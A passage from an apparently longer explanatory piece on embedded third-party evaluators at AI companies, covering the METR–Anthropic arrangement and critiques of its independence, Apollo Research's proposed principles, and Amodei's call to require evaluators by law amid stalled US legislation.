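Audits that last for months or years could avoid some of the work of starting afresh each time. Evaluators who work inside a company learn its systems once, can watch models before release, and may notice problems they wouldn't have known to ask about. This lowers c for each new question and raises d. Several companies have agreed to give evaluators this access, and in the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

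Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the arrangement at Anthropic can't work as a check because METR has too few staff and Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for financial auditors would probably exclude METR from the work.

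Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, a developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can send them home. But evaluators without legal power may still find and publish things that outsiders would have missed, so Gyges's criticism applies more to deterrence than to detection. The ties between evaluators and developers are a more general problem, because few people understand these systems well and many of those who do have worked with one another.

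*Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, which does this work itself, also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions. It proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims made by the developer, such as a claim that its monitoring covers every copy of a model in internal use, and report publicly whether they hold. This would give auditors a clear standard, which the field has lacked, but a developer that writes its own claims can leave out the awkward ones. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

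*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of AI development. This would answer the objection that a company can withdraw access whenever it likes, provided the law also settled who chose and paid the evaluators. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports little enthusiasm for the proposals outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for an AI bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto one.
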